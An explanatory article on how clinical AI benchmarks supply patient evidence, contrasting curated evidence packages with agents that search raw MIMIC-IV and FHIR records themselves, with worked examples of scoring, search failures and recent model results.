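# Curated and self-retrieved evidence in clinical AI benchmarks

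## Patient records, benchmarks and AI agents

A clinical AI benchmark is a set of medical questions with known answers that researchers use to score language models. Many benchmarks take their questions from real hospital records, which are often too long to fit in a prompt. Most designers therefore select the relevant parts of a patient's record in advance, and the model answers from that selection. In a newer kind of benchmark, the model gets a patient number, a question and search tools, and has to find the evidence itself.

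The same question can be posed with curated evidence or with evidence the model must retrieve itself. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) asks when patient 10018845 last had a phosphate test, a common laboratory measurement. The answer is 06:30 on 10 October 2184 (all dates are moved into the future to protect privacy). If the prompt included a summary of the patient's final day in hospital, with a dozen test results and their times, the model would only have to find the right line and copy the time. The benchmark instead provides the patient number and a database. The model has to work out which part of the database holds laboratory results, what the phosphate test is called there, which rows belong to this patient and which of those is the latest. Medical knowledge about phosphate is not enough to complete these steps.

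An evidence package is the patient information that benchmark designers select and place in the prompt. Under curated input, the model answers from this package and cannot search. Under self-retrieval, the model starts with a patient identifier and tools, and works on the raw record, which consists of the stored tables, notes and images before anyone has selected what matters for the question.

Many questions require a forecast rather than a fact. In *ClinSeekAgent*, for example, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask models to predict which drug a patient will receive next or whether an intensive care stay will exceed seven days. Each such question needs a prediction time, the point in the patient's history at which it is supposed to be asked. Anything added to the record after that point must be hidden from the model.

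### What a patient record contains

An electronic health record is the digital file that hospitals and clinics build up as they treat someone. Strictly, an electronic *medical* record covers one provider and a *health* record covers several, as *Sepsis in silico* explains, but people use the two terms interchangeably. *Methods for enhancing the reproducibility of biomedical research findings* sorts the contents into four kinds: coded tables that list diagnoses and procedures in a controlled vocabulary such as the International Classification of Diseases; laboratory results and prescriptions, which have a looser format that varies between systems; free text, such as doctors' and nurses' notes; and image files, such as X-rays.

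Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file at each of 730,968 emergency visits in one American health system. In 2006, the year the record system went live, the median visit had 5 earlier notes. By 2022 it had 359, or 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. The count left out laboratory and radiology reports, so the full records were even longer.

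*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found a median of only 4,285 words per patient in another health system. But that study counted each patient once, including people with a single clinic appointment, whereas Patterson and colleagues counted each emergency visit, which gives frequent visitors more weight. The records in benchmarks built on hospital stays are probably nearer the long end of the range.

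Much of the text in patient records is repeated. Steinkamp and colleagues searched 104 million notes for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes, and marked 50.1% of all words as duplicates. They attribute this to the design of record software rather than to carelessness. The software is designed around a new document for every encounter and every author, so copying old text forward is the main way to keep an important fact in view. But mistakes get copied too, and a reader or search tool may find the same wrong statement in a dozen places with no sign of where it started.

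Records are also incomplete because patients go to more than one place for care. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the health records of 246,128 volunteers in a large American research program with insurance claims for the same people. It counted diagnosis, procedure and drug codes by month, and found that 59.4% of the activity across the two sources fell in months when only one source showed any. Part of that gap exists because the program typically collects records only from the institution where a volunteer signed up, but a dataset from a single hospital has the same limitation.

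Even within one hospital, a chart contains only what somebody wrote down. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) point out in *Synthetic Hospital* that when a model's test answer disagrees with the chart, it can be hard to tell whether the model reasoned badly or the chart is incomplete.

### MIMIC-IV and FHIR

Privacy law keeps researchers from accessing most hospital records, which is why so many benchmarks use the same dataset, MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current version covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, with 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 intensive care stays among them (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). Anyone who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement can get access.

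An earlier paper, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), describes the dataset's structure. One group of tables covers admissions, transfers between wards, laboratory results, prescriptions, orders and billing codes for the whole hospital. Another holds what intensive care staff chart at the bedside. Free text is in a companion dataset that contains only discharge summaries and radiology reports, so it lacks the daily progress notes that make up much of a working chart. Chest X-rays are in a separate linked collection.

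To protect patients, the makers replaced names and other identifying text with underscores and shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. The shift preserves intervals, so two tests done four hours apart in Boston are still four hours apart in MIMIC-IV. Otherwise, they deliberately left the data uncleaned. Each row in the laboratory table identifies its test by a number, and the readable name is in a second table. To find the right rows for the phosphate question, a model has to either look up the number for phosphate first or join the two tables in one query.

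Hospitals run many different database systems, and a search routine written for one won't work on another. The common solution is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, pronounced "fire"), a standard from the organization HL7 for exchanging healthcare information electronically. Its basic unit is the resource, a small structured document for one thing, such as a patient, a diagnosis, a test result or a prescription. Resources refer to one another, so a test result includes a reference to its patient. A program fetches resources by querying a server, for instance for all observations on a given patient after a given date.

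FHIR makes records portable but bulky. Lee and colleagues found an average of about 9,000 resources per patient in a FHIR version of MIMIC-IV data. Yet 80% of their 2,931 questions depend on at most two resources, and for roughly 24% the correct result is empty because the record contains nothing that matches. The same question may need no resources for one patient and hundreds for another, so a model can't predict the number from the wording.

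### Tokens, context windows and tool calls

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Patterson and colleagues' figures for 2022, the median chart length was 58,662 words, and the median token count was 98,308, or about 1.7 tokens per word. Structured formats use far more tokens because they also include field names and brackets. An average patient record in Lee and colleagues' benchmark is about 3 million tokens as FHIR text.

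A model's context window is the number of tokens it can process at once, including the instructions, the patient data and its own output. Wu and colleagues set it at 100,000 tokens when they tried putting whole records in the prompt. With room reserved for reasoning and the answer, records longer than about 83,000 tokens did not fit. This excluded 952 of the 1,800 questions in their text-only benchmark, 520 of which had records longer than 250,000 tokens. A larger window would fit more records, but the model would still have to find two relevant entries among thousands.

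Models can get around the limit by searching the record. A language model produces only text, but that text can name a tool and supply its inputs in an agreed format, such as a request to search a table for a keyword. Software outside the model runs the request and adds the result to the model's context. This exchange is called a tool call. In *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), models carry out tasks based on real specialist consultations, and a task takes 27 tool calls on average. The models never receive the whole record, only what their queries return.

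An agent is a language model that acts over several rounds, calling tools and reading their output before it answers. But *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, found that researchers use "AI agent" and its variants inconsistently, with some stressing autonomy and others memory or tool use.

Every agent has a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, instructions, budget and stopping rule. Wu and colleagues' scaffold has 16 tools for searching records and handling answers, plus 6 for images, and it stops the agent after 200 rounds. The same model might well get a different score with three tools and ten rounds.

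### Precision, recall and F1

Many clinical questions have a list as their answer. Suppose the correct diagnoses for a hospital stay are heart failure, acute kidney injury, type 2 diabetes and atrial fibrillation, and a model answers with heart failure, acute kidney injury, type 2 diabetes, pneumonia and anemia. Three of its five answers are right. Precision is the share of given answers that are right, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of right answers that the model gave, here 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two:

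F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The formula is a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both parts are reasonably high. This matters because either part is easy to inflate alone.

| Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five diagnoses, three right | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| One diagnosis, right | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
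| Forty diagnoses, including all four right ones | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Wu and colleagues compute F1 for each question and then average the scores, often reporting the result on a scale of 0 to 100. When a question has one correct answer and the model gives one answer, F1 is either 1 or 0, so the average over such questions equals accuracy. Of the 1,800 questions in their text benchmark, 720 are yes-or-no predictions of risk, so the overall score combines accuracy on those with partial credit for answers that are lists.

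F1 also depends on what counts as a match. In that benchmark, an answer must match the correct label exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. If the model in the example had written "acute renal failure", an older name for much the same condition as "acute kidney injury", it would have had two matches instead of three, and its F1 would have dropped from 0.67 to 0.44. Wu and colleagues use a looser rule, based on similarity of meaning, for list questions in their benchmark with X-rays, and the older name might well count as a match under that rule. Standard F1 also does not account for medical importance, so missing a stroke lowers the score as much as missing a rash. Park and colleagues therefore weight diagnoses by severity.

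### Four things behind one score

A benchmark score depends on the model, the evidence supply (what patient information reaches the model, and how), the scaffold and the scoring rule. Published scores usually differ in several of these at once. The best agent in Liu and colleagues' tests completed 46% of its tasks. It ran on GPT-5.5 and had to place orders and write notes in records derived from Stanford patients. The best agent in Lee and colleagues' tests, which ran on the older o4-mini and looked up facts in records from Boston, answered 50% of its questions correctly. Comparing these two scores can't show how much difficulty comes from having to find the evidence.

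A cleaner test gives the same model the same question twice, once with an evidence package and once with only the patient identifier and tools, and scores both answers against the same label. The aim is to see how the model's score and mistakes change when only the evidence supply changes. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark this way and hid later information by the same rules in both conditions. The comparison still isn't perfectly clean, because a model that searches needs tools and extra rounds that a model with a package doesn't, so part of the scaffold changes along with the evidence.

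## How benchmarks choose what the model sees

Evidence packages range from a paragraph written for an exam to a patient's whole chart. A paired comparison measures self-retrieval against one particular package, so its result depends on how that package was made. Wu and colleagues, for example, took their packages from three existing benchmarks, EHR-Bench, EHRXQA and MedMod, and removed information that would not yet have been available. The designers of those benchmarks had already decided what to include and how to present it.

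### Exam vignettes

Exam vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients followed by a question, give the model the most selective evidence. MedQA, a widely used benchmark, consists of such questions from medical licensing exams. The question writer knows the answer from the start and includes the symptoms, history and test results that point to it, and perhaps a few that make the wrong options tempting. The vignette is written in ordinary prose and isn't drawn from a larger patient record.

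Park and colleagues built their synthetic charts by breaking vignettes into separate findings, which shows how dense the vignettes are. One of their questions describes an emergency patient with thirst, heavy urination and confusion. The answer is hyperosmolar hyperglycemic state, a dangerous complication of diabetes. A language model extracted 26 findings from the case, with heavy urination labeled as key and the diabetes drug metformin as background.

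Park and colleagues then joined this vignette with two others to make one patient with three hospital encounters. The resulting chart has 34 sections, 13 of them highly relevant to the benchmark's search task for that patient. In Lee and colleagues' hospital data, by contrast, most questions depend on no more than two entries among thousands. A chart assembled from vignettes is probably easier to search than a real one of the same length, because exam writers wrote most of its contents to be relevant. Other designers turn vignettes into conversations in which the model has to ask for the findings.

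### Chosen excerpts

When a benchmark shows the model an excerpt from a longer document, it matters whether the designers chose the excerpt before or after the question. *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier dataset whose designers first extracted a passage as evidence and then used a model to generate a question that fit it, so the passage was bound to contain the answer.

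Software can also pick excerpts using only the question. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025), a program cuts a patient's notes into 512-token pieces. It runs two searches, one for pieces similar in meaning to the question and one for pieces that share its words. It then merges the two rankings, rescores the top pieces, and places only the best ones in the prompt, in date order.

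This program has no access to the answer, so it can miss the deciding passage. For a question about why a patient stopped taking a drug, it might retrieve ten notes that name the drug and miss the one that describes a rash. The model can't request more notes, and a wrong answer caused by the missing note would be scored the same as one caused by misunderstanding the notes.

### Discharge summaries

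A discharge summary is the account of a hospital stay that a doctor writes when the patient leaves. By then, the doctor knows how the stay turned out and has decided which events were important. A benchmark built on these summaries therefore uses information that a doctor has already selected for medical reasons.

Kweon and colleagues also selected patients by the length of their summaries. They began with 331,794 summaries from 145,915 patients in MIMIC-IV. Each patient's summaries averaged about 8,000 tokens in total. Most open models at the time could process 4,000 tokens, and some could process 8,000. To leave room for the question and answer, they kept only patients with at most 7,000 tokens of summaries, about 70% of the total. The other 30% had the longest summaries, and they may well be the patients whose doctors would most want help with reading.

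Kweon and colleagues drew 1,000 patients from those who qualified. For each patient, GPT-4 read the summaries and wrote a question, a correct answer and four wrong options. Three clinicians then checked the results, removing 38 questions and revising 206 others, along with 338 answers and 966 wrong options. They revised some wrong options because the summary never mentioned them, which made them easy to rule out. The tested model reads the doctors' original summaries with only some blank space removed.

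GPT-4 wrote each question from the same text that the tested model would later read, so that text always contains the answer. The questions aren't necessarily easy, since 553 of the 962 that remained come with two or three summaries, and some ask how a treatment changed between stays. But the model isn't given the laboratory tables, prescriptions or bedside charts, so it can't see a test result that the doctor didn't mention. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a newer benchmark, asks series of related questions and supplies the patient's full sequence of discharge summaries, but it still relies on what the discharging doctors chose to write down.

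### The last 24 hours: EHR-Bench

A time-based rule avoids any judgment about which facts matter. *EHR-R1* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used such a rule to build EHR-Bench from MIMIC-IV, first rearranging each patient's record into a sequence of events. An event is everything of one type recorded at one moment, so a blood panel with more than 20 results counts as one event, and so does a move to another ward.

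Liao and colleagues needed a time for each event to put them in order, but some MIMIC-IV tables don't have one. Diagnosis codes have no time, so they placed them one minute before the patient left the hospital or emergency department. Procedure codes have only a date, so they set the time to one second before midnight. They also moved the patient's main complaint and social history from the discharge record to the admission, reasoning that staff would have known these on arrival. Wu and colleagues later found that sorting by the time of the event lets some information into the prompt too early.

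Each question starts from a point in this sequence. For 24 of the 42 tasks, the model must predict the contents of the next event, such as the drugs a doctor prescribes. The instruction names the type of event, so the model doesn't have to predict whether to list drugs or laboratory tests. The other 18 tasks require a yes-or-no answer, for example on whether the patient will die in intensive care within three days.

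The input covers only the previous 24 hours. Liao and colleagues dropped any case with fewer than 10 or more than 100 events in that period, rather than shortening the long ones. They attribute the 24-hour limit to context length and computing resources, which are unrelated to how far back a doctor would look. The 100-event limit also removes the busiest days, which probably include those of some very sick patients.

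Liao and colleagues then drew about 21,000 test cases, giving more weight to rare answers so that common ones wouldn't dominate. This makes the test more varied, but its mix of cases no longer matches the hospital's, so a model's score on the test may differ from its score on the hospital's incoming patients.

The prompt presents the events in Markdown, a simple text format for headings, lists and tables. Each event has a heading with its type and exact time. Below the heading, a single record appears as a short list and multiple records appear as a table. The instruction comes after all the events.

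One of the published examples concerns an 88-year-old woman on a cardiology ward. It has 26 dated events, and 18 of them are orders, pharmacy entries or prescriptions. Many of the order rows contain only "Medications" or "General Care". Three events hold laboratory results and one is a chest X-ray report. The only explicit statement of why she is in the hospital is a line in that report about an assessment before heart valve replacement surgery, and the time rule gives this line no more prominence than an order for potassium.

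So the selection has no access to the answer, and it leaves the model with plenty of irrelevant material. But the prompt also gives models that have not trained on MIMIC-IV a list of 100 possible answers, including the correct ones, or all the possible answers if the task has fewer than 100. With the list, these models don't have to guess the official wording, which the scoring requires. Hospital diagnoses, though, have 24,467 possible labels, so the list also rules out more than 99% of them before the model has read anything about the patient.

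In *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked models to write discharge summaries from the last 24 or 48 hours of a stay. They turned each table row into a sentence and replaced clock times with gaps such as "12 minutes later". To find the time between two distant events, a model has to add up all the gaps between them, whereas in EHR-Bench it can subtract one time from another. The 48-hour window held about 1,940 tokens on average and the 24-hour window 500. With so little text in either, the choice of window can decide whether an important event appears at all.

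### Linking chest X-rays to the record

EHRXQA and MedMod combine patient records from MIMIC-IV with chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The two databases use the same patient numbers, so finding all of a patient's X-rays is simple. But one patient may have many X-rays over several stays, so the designers still have to decide which X-ray belongs with which part of the record.

EHRXQA asks questions about X-ray studies, each of which is one examination and may include several images. Some questions ask whether a particular finding is present in a study, some ask for a list of findings, and others ask what changed between two studies of the same patient. The model receives the selected studies, their identifiers and the record data that the designers chose for the task, so it doesn't need to work out which earlier study to use when describing a change.

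*MedMod* (Elsharief, Shurrab and colleagues, 2025) links X-rays with patients' measurements for five tasks about a hospital stay, which cover clinical conditions, death in the hospital, dangerous decline, length of stay and findings on the X-ray. In Wu and colleagues' version, one task is to predict whether an intensive care patient will die within 24 hours. A fixed rule determines which X-ray accompanies the patient's measurements, regardless of whether the image is relevant to the question. In intensive care, an X-ray can be out of date within hours.

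Elsharief and colleagues designed their benchmark for neural networks that are trained on these tasks and don't read prompts. *MedFuse* (2022), an earlier system for the same two kinds of data, uses one network to encode the measurements and another to encode the image, then combines the results. A language model needs the measurements as text. Wu and colleagues kept the original selection and pairing rules but put the packages into prompts, so a format that suited the trained networks may not be ideal for language models.

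A task that requires both health records and chest X-rays also leaves out every patient who never had an X-ray. Doctors usually order an X-ray because they suspect a problem, so patients with images are likely to differ from those without. *A Benchmark on EHR and Chest X-Ray Fusion* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for concentrating on overall performance when both kinds of data are present.

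### Long documents and whole charts

The least selective evidence packages contain long documents or an entire chart. LongHealth, as *Medmarks* (2026) describes it, has 400 multiple-choice questions about 20 fictional patients, each with 5,090 to 6,754 words of documents. The designers knew the answers because they invented the patients, but they didn't cut the documents down to the passages relevant to each question.

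LongHealth uses this material in three tasks. In the first, the patient's documents contain the answer, and the test repeats each question five times with the documents in a different order to show whether the model's answer depends on where the evidence appears. The second task adds documents from unrelated patients. The third leaves out the patient's own documents, and the model should recognize that it can't answer.

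In MedAlign, clinicians wrote instructions for a model to carry out on long, real patient records, and nobody selected the relevant passages in advance. Park and colleagues consider benchmarks of this type clinically realistic, but the answer key has the same gaps as the charts, so a model that correctly infers an unrecorded diagnosis may lose points.

*MedLoCoMo* (2026) turns a patient's history into something like a long conversation, with each hospital admission as one session. Its 100 timelines average about 1,670 turns and 74,500 tokens, which is shorter than the median chart in Patterson and colleagues' emergency department data. Some of the benchmark's questions are adversarial, and the model should decline to answer them.

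When Wu and colleagues tested full records, they shortened charts that were too long for the prompt by removing the oldest entries first, which turns a whole chart back into a time window, although a much longer one. Even a chart that fits can be hard to use. *MedLoCoMo* cites earlier research in which models did worse as prompts grew longer, or when the relevant passage was in a less prominent position. The less evidence is selected in advance, the more the result depends on the model's ability to find a few relevant lines in a long text.

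### What packages give away and withhold

Curated evidence can make a question easier without supplying any medical knowledge, for example by showing which facts matter. If a vignette mentions that a patient recently traveled to a malaria region, an experienced test taker will suspect that the trip is relevant. In a real chart, the trip might be one line in a nurse's note among hundreds of others.

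A package can also determine which source the model relies on. A patient's drugs may be listed in an admission interview, a prescription table, a pharmacy log and a discharge summary, and these records don't always agree. The prescription table, for example, shows what a doctor ordered, which isn't always what the patient took. If a benchmark includes only the discharge summary, the model doesn't have to choose between conflicting records.

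The period EHR-Bench selects is another hint, effectively an instruction to base the answer on the last 24 hours. Liao and colleagues also used MIMIC-IV-CDM, a benchmark on four abdominal diseases. It goes further by keeping only the most recent information of each type, without dates, so the model doesn't have to decide whether a result is too old to use. They describe this input as less noisy and the task as simpler.

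Finally, a model given a package can often assume that the question has an answer. Every question in *EHRNoteQA* comes from text that the model can read, so "the record doesn't say" is never correct. Lee and colleagues' benchmark includes questions that match nothing in the record, and LongHealth's third task and the adversarial questions in *MedLoCoMo* directly test whether a model will decline to answer. A model that always answers confidently could do very well on *EHRNoteQA* but fail all of these tests.

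But packages also withhold evidence, which can make questions harder. A time window, for example, leaves out older precedents. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which a model had to predict a patient's next hospital unit. The patient had gone to the correct unit two weeks earlier, after a similar orthopedic visit. A 24-hour window can't include that earlier visit, so the model has to guess from the hospital's usual practice.

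A curated package can include an image but omit the report that describes it. In another of Wu and colleagues' cases, a model was asked which diseases were visible in the upper right lung or the upper part of the central chest. The radiology report noted a cloudy area in the upper right lung. When the model could search, it found the report, examined the X-ray and correctly answered pneumonia. It failed with the curated package, which lacked the report. The model did better with search because it had a radiologist's reading of the image, rather than because it was better at reading X-rays.

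Contradictory entries disappear when designers clean up the data. Kruse and colleagues kept only the latest of several identical records from a short period, which removes clutter and loses little. The rule in MIMIC-IV-CDM is riskier because it also removes older results that differ from the latest one. If a patient's hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has dropped from 14 to 9 in two days, the patient may be bleeding. A model given only the 9 can't distinguish this from long-standing anemia.

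A curated score can therefore overstate how well a model would do with the full record if the prompt contains hints, or understate it if evidence is missing. Both problems can occur in the same prompt. If a model does better when it finds the evidence itself, it may be good at searching, the curated package may have lacked evidence, or both.

### One patient, three packages

Suppose a 71-year-old man is in the hospital with pneumonia. His creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, is 1.9 mg/dL, which is high. The question is whether his kidney function has recently become much worse. The answer is no, because his creatinine has been between 1.7 and 1.8 for the past year. Years ago it was 0.9, and a dozen later notes still list that as his baseline because doctors copied it from earlier notes.

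| Package | Evidence about his kidneys | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exam vignette | Today's creatinine of 1.9 and his usual value of 1.8 | Easy |
| Whole chart | Today's 1.9, a year of results between 1.7 and 1.8, and a dozen notes with a baseline of 0.9 | Hard |
| Last 24 hours | Two results, both 1.9 | Impossible |

With the vignette, the model only has to compare two numbers. The writer has picked the right comparison, left out the outdated one, and hinted that the usual value matters by mentioning it.

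The whole chart contains the same evidence, but the model has to find it and resolve a contradiction. If the model relies on the notes, the patient's creatinine will seem to have doubled, which would suggest a sudden kidney injury. To answer correctly, it has to check the dates and give more weight to a year of measurements than to a figure that doctors kept copying.

The 24-hour window doesn't contain enough information to distinguish a man with long-standing kidney disease from one whose kidneys failed two days before he arrived, because two equal results fit both. If the benchmark accepts only yes or no, the model may guess correctly and get full credit. If it guesses wrong, it is marked down for an error that a kidney specialist could just as easily have made with the same prompt. With search tools, the model could look up the past year's results, but it would first have to identify what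 is missing, and it might find the copied notes instead.

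## How an agent finds evidence in a raw record

An agent searching for the pneumonia patient's older creatinine results has to choose where to look, interpret what it finds and decide when it has seen enough. Wu and colleagues define this procedure formally for their search scaffold, ClinSeekAgent. The definition fits most other clinical agents with small changes.

### The search procedure

A task has five parts:

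x = (p, t, q, M, Y)

Here p is the patient identifier, t is the prediction time, q is the question, M contains any links to images, and Y is the answer format, sometimes with a list of permitted answers. For the man with pneumonia, p is his patient number, t is the present, q is whether his kidney function has recently become much worse, M is empty, and Y is yes or no; his creatinine results aren't part of x.

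The model then works in steps. Before each step it has the task and a history, which pairs every earlier action with its result:

history before step k = (action 1, result 1), …, (action k − 1, result k − 1)

From these it chooses the next action:

action k ~ π( · | x, history before step k)

Here, π is the model's policy, the probability it gives to each possible action, and ~ means that the action is sampled from those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore take different routes. If the action is a tool call, its result is added to the history and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer.

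Liu and colleagues describe the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The state is the whole record, which the agent never sees directly. In their benchmark, some actions, such as ordering a drug, also change the state.

The model chooses when to stop searching based on the same history it uses to choose its other actions, and nothing outside the model checks whether the evidence is sufficient. If the first search for the man with pneumonia returns three old notes with a baseline creatinine of 0.9, the model may well stop searching and answer yes.

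### Tools for searching a record

An agent can act only through its tools. Three of Wu and colleagues' tools are for loading the record, writing down reasoning and submitting the answer. The rest fall into six groups.

| Tools | What they return |
|---|---|
| Schema inspection | Names and descriptions of tables and columns, and the distinct values in a column |
| Time search | Records from a chosen period, event counts for each table, or a table's latest entries |
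| Keyword and value search | Rows that contain a word or exactly match a value |
| SQL | The result of a database query, which can join tables, count rows or compute averages |
| Label lookup | Official terms that resemble a word in spelling or meaning |
| Imaging | A viewable X-ray, probabilities for 18 chest conditions, a draft report, the location of a finding, or outlines of the anatomy |

Label lookup searches the vocabulary of allowed answers rather than the patient's record. An agent that has found evidence of kidney failure still needs the benchmark's official name for it. Some of the imaging tools interpret the X-ray for the agent, so if the classifier misses a pneumonia, its mistake enters the history as evidence.

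Lee and colleagues let some agents write their own FHIR queries and gave others a simpler retriever that fetches every resource of one type for a patient. Some agents could also run Python code on the data they retrieved.

### From an old prescription to a brain bleed

One of Wu and colleagues' cases shows why the history matters. The agent had to predict a drug, and its first round of searches returned a pending order for a CT scan and an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, which the patient had received earlier. Based on the old prescription alone, the obvious prediction was the same anticoagulant.

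A pending order suggested that the record might contain a report elsewhere. In the next round, the agent requested the report, which described a large bleed inside the skull. An anticoagulant would make such a bleed worse, so the agent correctly predicted the drug that reverses the anticoagulant's effect. An agent that had to issue all its searches at once never retrieved the report and predicted the anticoagulant.

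The early finding about the anticoagulant became more important after the second search because it explained why the patient would need a reversal drug. Liao, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentEHR* that facts in patient records often become relevant only later. This causes trouble for scaffolds that replace the history with a summary to save space, since a summary written too early can drop a fact that matters later. When they used a standard summarizing method with Grok-4.1-fast, its average F1 fell from 0.250 to 0.224. A scaffold that kept the full history and added a summary scored 0.261.

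### Where searches break

Many failures occur because the agent searches the wrong part of the record. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an agent was asked how many times a patient had ostomy output, which is waste collected through a surgical opening in the abdomen. The agent treated this as a procedure, fetched 98 procedure entries, found no match and answered 0. It missed the correct answer, 68, because the database files ostomy output under observations.

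An agent can also choose the right type of entry but the wrong code. In another example, the agent used a code from LOINC, an international system for naming tests and measurements, to search for a respiratory rate below 23. The database used a local code, so the query returned nothing, and the agent reported that there was no such measurement, although there was one at 02:00.

In both cases, the agent took an empty result as a fact about the patient. Mistakes in the query can mislead an agent in the same way. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, warn that one malformed search parameter can return nothing without any error message. An empty result is correct for 110 of the 424 test questions they took from Lee and colleagues' benchmark, so an agent whose every search failed could still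 score 26% by always answering "none".

Time filters cause subtler errors. In *ART*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) found that some agents reported no recent potassium result when the record contained one, probably because of a bad date filter or an incomplete query. Other agents returned an old result as the latest because they hadn't requested the results in date order. Too narrow a time window may also return a plausible result, which gives the agent no obvious reason to widen it. In Wu and colleagues' case about a patient's next hospital unit, the agent widened its window after finding that the transfer was still pending, and so reached the similar visit from two weeks earlier.

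Sometimes the agent retrieves the right entry but doesn't follow its link to the information it needs. In one of Lee and colleagues' questions, the agent had to count how often a patient was prescribed famotidine, which reduces stomach acid, during the last hospital visit. The agent fetched all 77 medication orders, including the right one. The orders linked to separate entries with the drug names, but the agent looked for the names in the orders themselves and answered 0 instead of 1.

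Retrieving too much is a problem too. When agents had found everything they needed, Lee and colleagues saw more correct answers if the results contained fewer irrelevant entries. Long results are also hard to count or average by reading. With the retriever alone, o4-mini found an average of 71% of the needed entries over several rounds but answered only 20% of questions correctly. When it could also run Python code, it found 68% of the entries and answered 50% of questions correctly.

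The last step is to put the answer in the right vocabulary. In the hospital unit case, a model with the full record in its prompt gave an answer that wasn't the name of any care unit in the record. Looking up the list of labels can prevent this, but an agent that does so too early may start choosing among plausible labels before reading much about the patient.

An agent's tools can also fail. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) introduced five kinds of fault into the tools for 100 of Lee and colleagues' questions, giving 500 trials per setup. The model GPT-OSS answered correctly in 133 trials with the ordinary scaffold, 175 with added instructions, and 187 with MedGuard, a scaffold designed for reliability. The difference between 175 and 187 was too uncertain to show that MedGuard was better than the added instructions.

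### Four benchmarks and their newest scores

The best score on FHIR-AgentBench, Lee and colleagues' lookup benchmark, was 50% in 2025. In May 2026, Knorr and colleagues reported 47% for o4-mini in their own scaffold, 52% for Gemini 3 Flash and 59% for GLM-5. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and its score rose from 20% to 77%.

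Knorr and colleagues conclude that the small model had mostly lacked specialization. It learned through practice how this particular server stores its data. But all the questions concern the same 100 patients, so the 77% is weak evidence of how the model would do at a hospital with different conventions. Most of the errors that remained after training involved links between entries, such as the one from a medication order to the drug's name.

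In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) improved an agent without retraining its model. They gave it short instructions based on its past failures and kept only those that fixed more answers than they broke. On their selection of FHIR-AgentBench questions, the score of the open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 51.5% to 58.2%. Instructions learned on three other benchmarks lowered its score to between 45.7% and 48.3%, because they led the agent to make calls in a form that FHIR-AgentBench's tools didn't accept. Instructions for searching a record with one set of tools can therefore fail with another.

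In AgentEHR-Bench, from Liao, Xuan and colleagues, the agent searches raw MIMIC tables to make predictions rather than look up stored facts. It predicts a patient's diagnoses, laboratory tests, microbiology tests, prescriptions, procedures or transfers. The best average F1 in the original paper, from January 2026, was 28.8 out of 100. Wu and colleagues later tested newer models on every task except prescriptions, and were stricter about hiding information from after the prediction point.

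| Model | Average F1 on AgentEHR-Bench |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.8 |
| ClinSeek-35B-A3B | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.5 |

These scores look low compared with those on FHIR-AgentBench, but even a perfect search wouldn't guarantee a correct prediction. Doctors may reasonably differ about which test to order next, and a prediction is scored as correct only if it matches what actually happened.

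PhysicianBench also requires the agent to act. It has 100 tasks with 670 checkpoints, and the agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it. In one task, a patient with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of hormones such as cortisol, reports worsening fatigue. The agent has to find the current hydrocortisone dose, hormone results and blood pressure trends, decide whether the dose is adequate, propose a change, refer the patient to a cardiologist and write a plan. In a run that Liu and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of this task's six checkpoints.

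GPT-5.5 had the top score, 46%, but succeeded on all three attempts for only 28% of tasks. Across the 12 models, about 12% of failed checkpoints tested data retrieval and about 50% tested clinical reasoning. Finding evidence may be harder than these shares suggest, because they depend on how many checkpoints of each type a task has, and because an agent can fail a reasoning checkpoint by overlooking a fact. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, said a patient was not taking a certain type of stomach drug when the chart listed one.

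GPT-5.5 also made more tool calls per task than Claude Opus 4.6 (42 versus 25), and Liu and colleagues suggest that this deeper exploration kept its answers closer to the record. But more searching isn't enough, since Kimi-K2.6 also made 42 calls per task and completed only 17% of the tasks.

The results from ART are now mainly of historical interest, since Mantravadi and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model did 200 tasks of each of three types:

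| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a laboratory value | 100% | 100% |
| Aggregate results over 24 hours | 28% | 64% |
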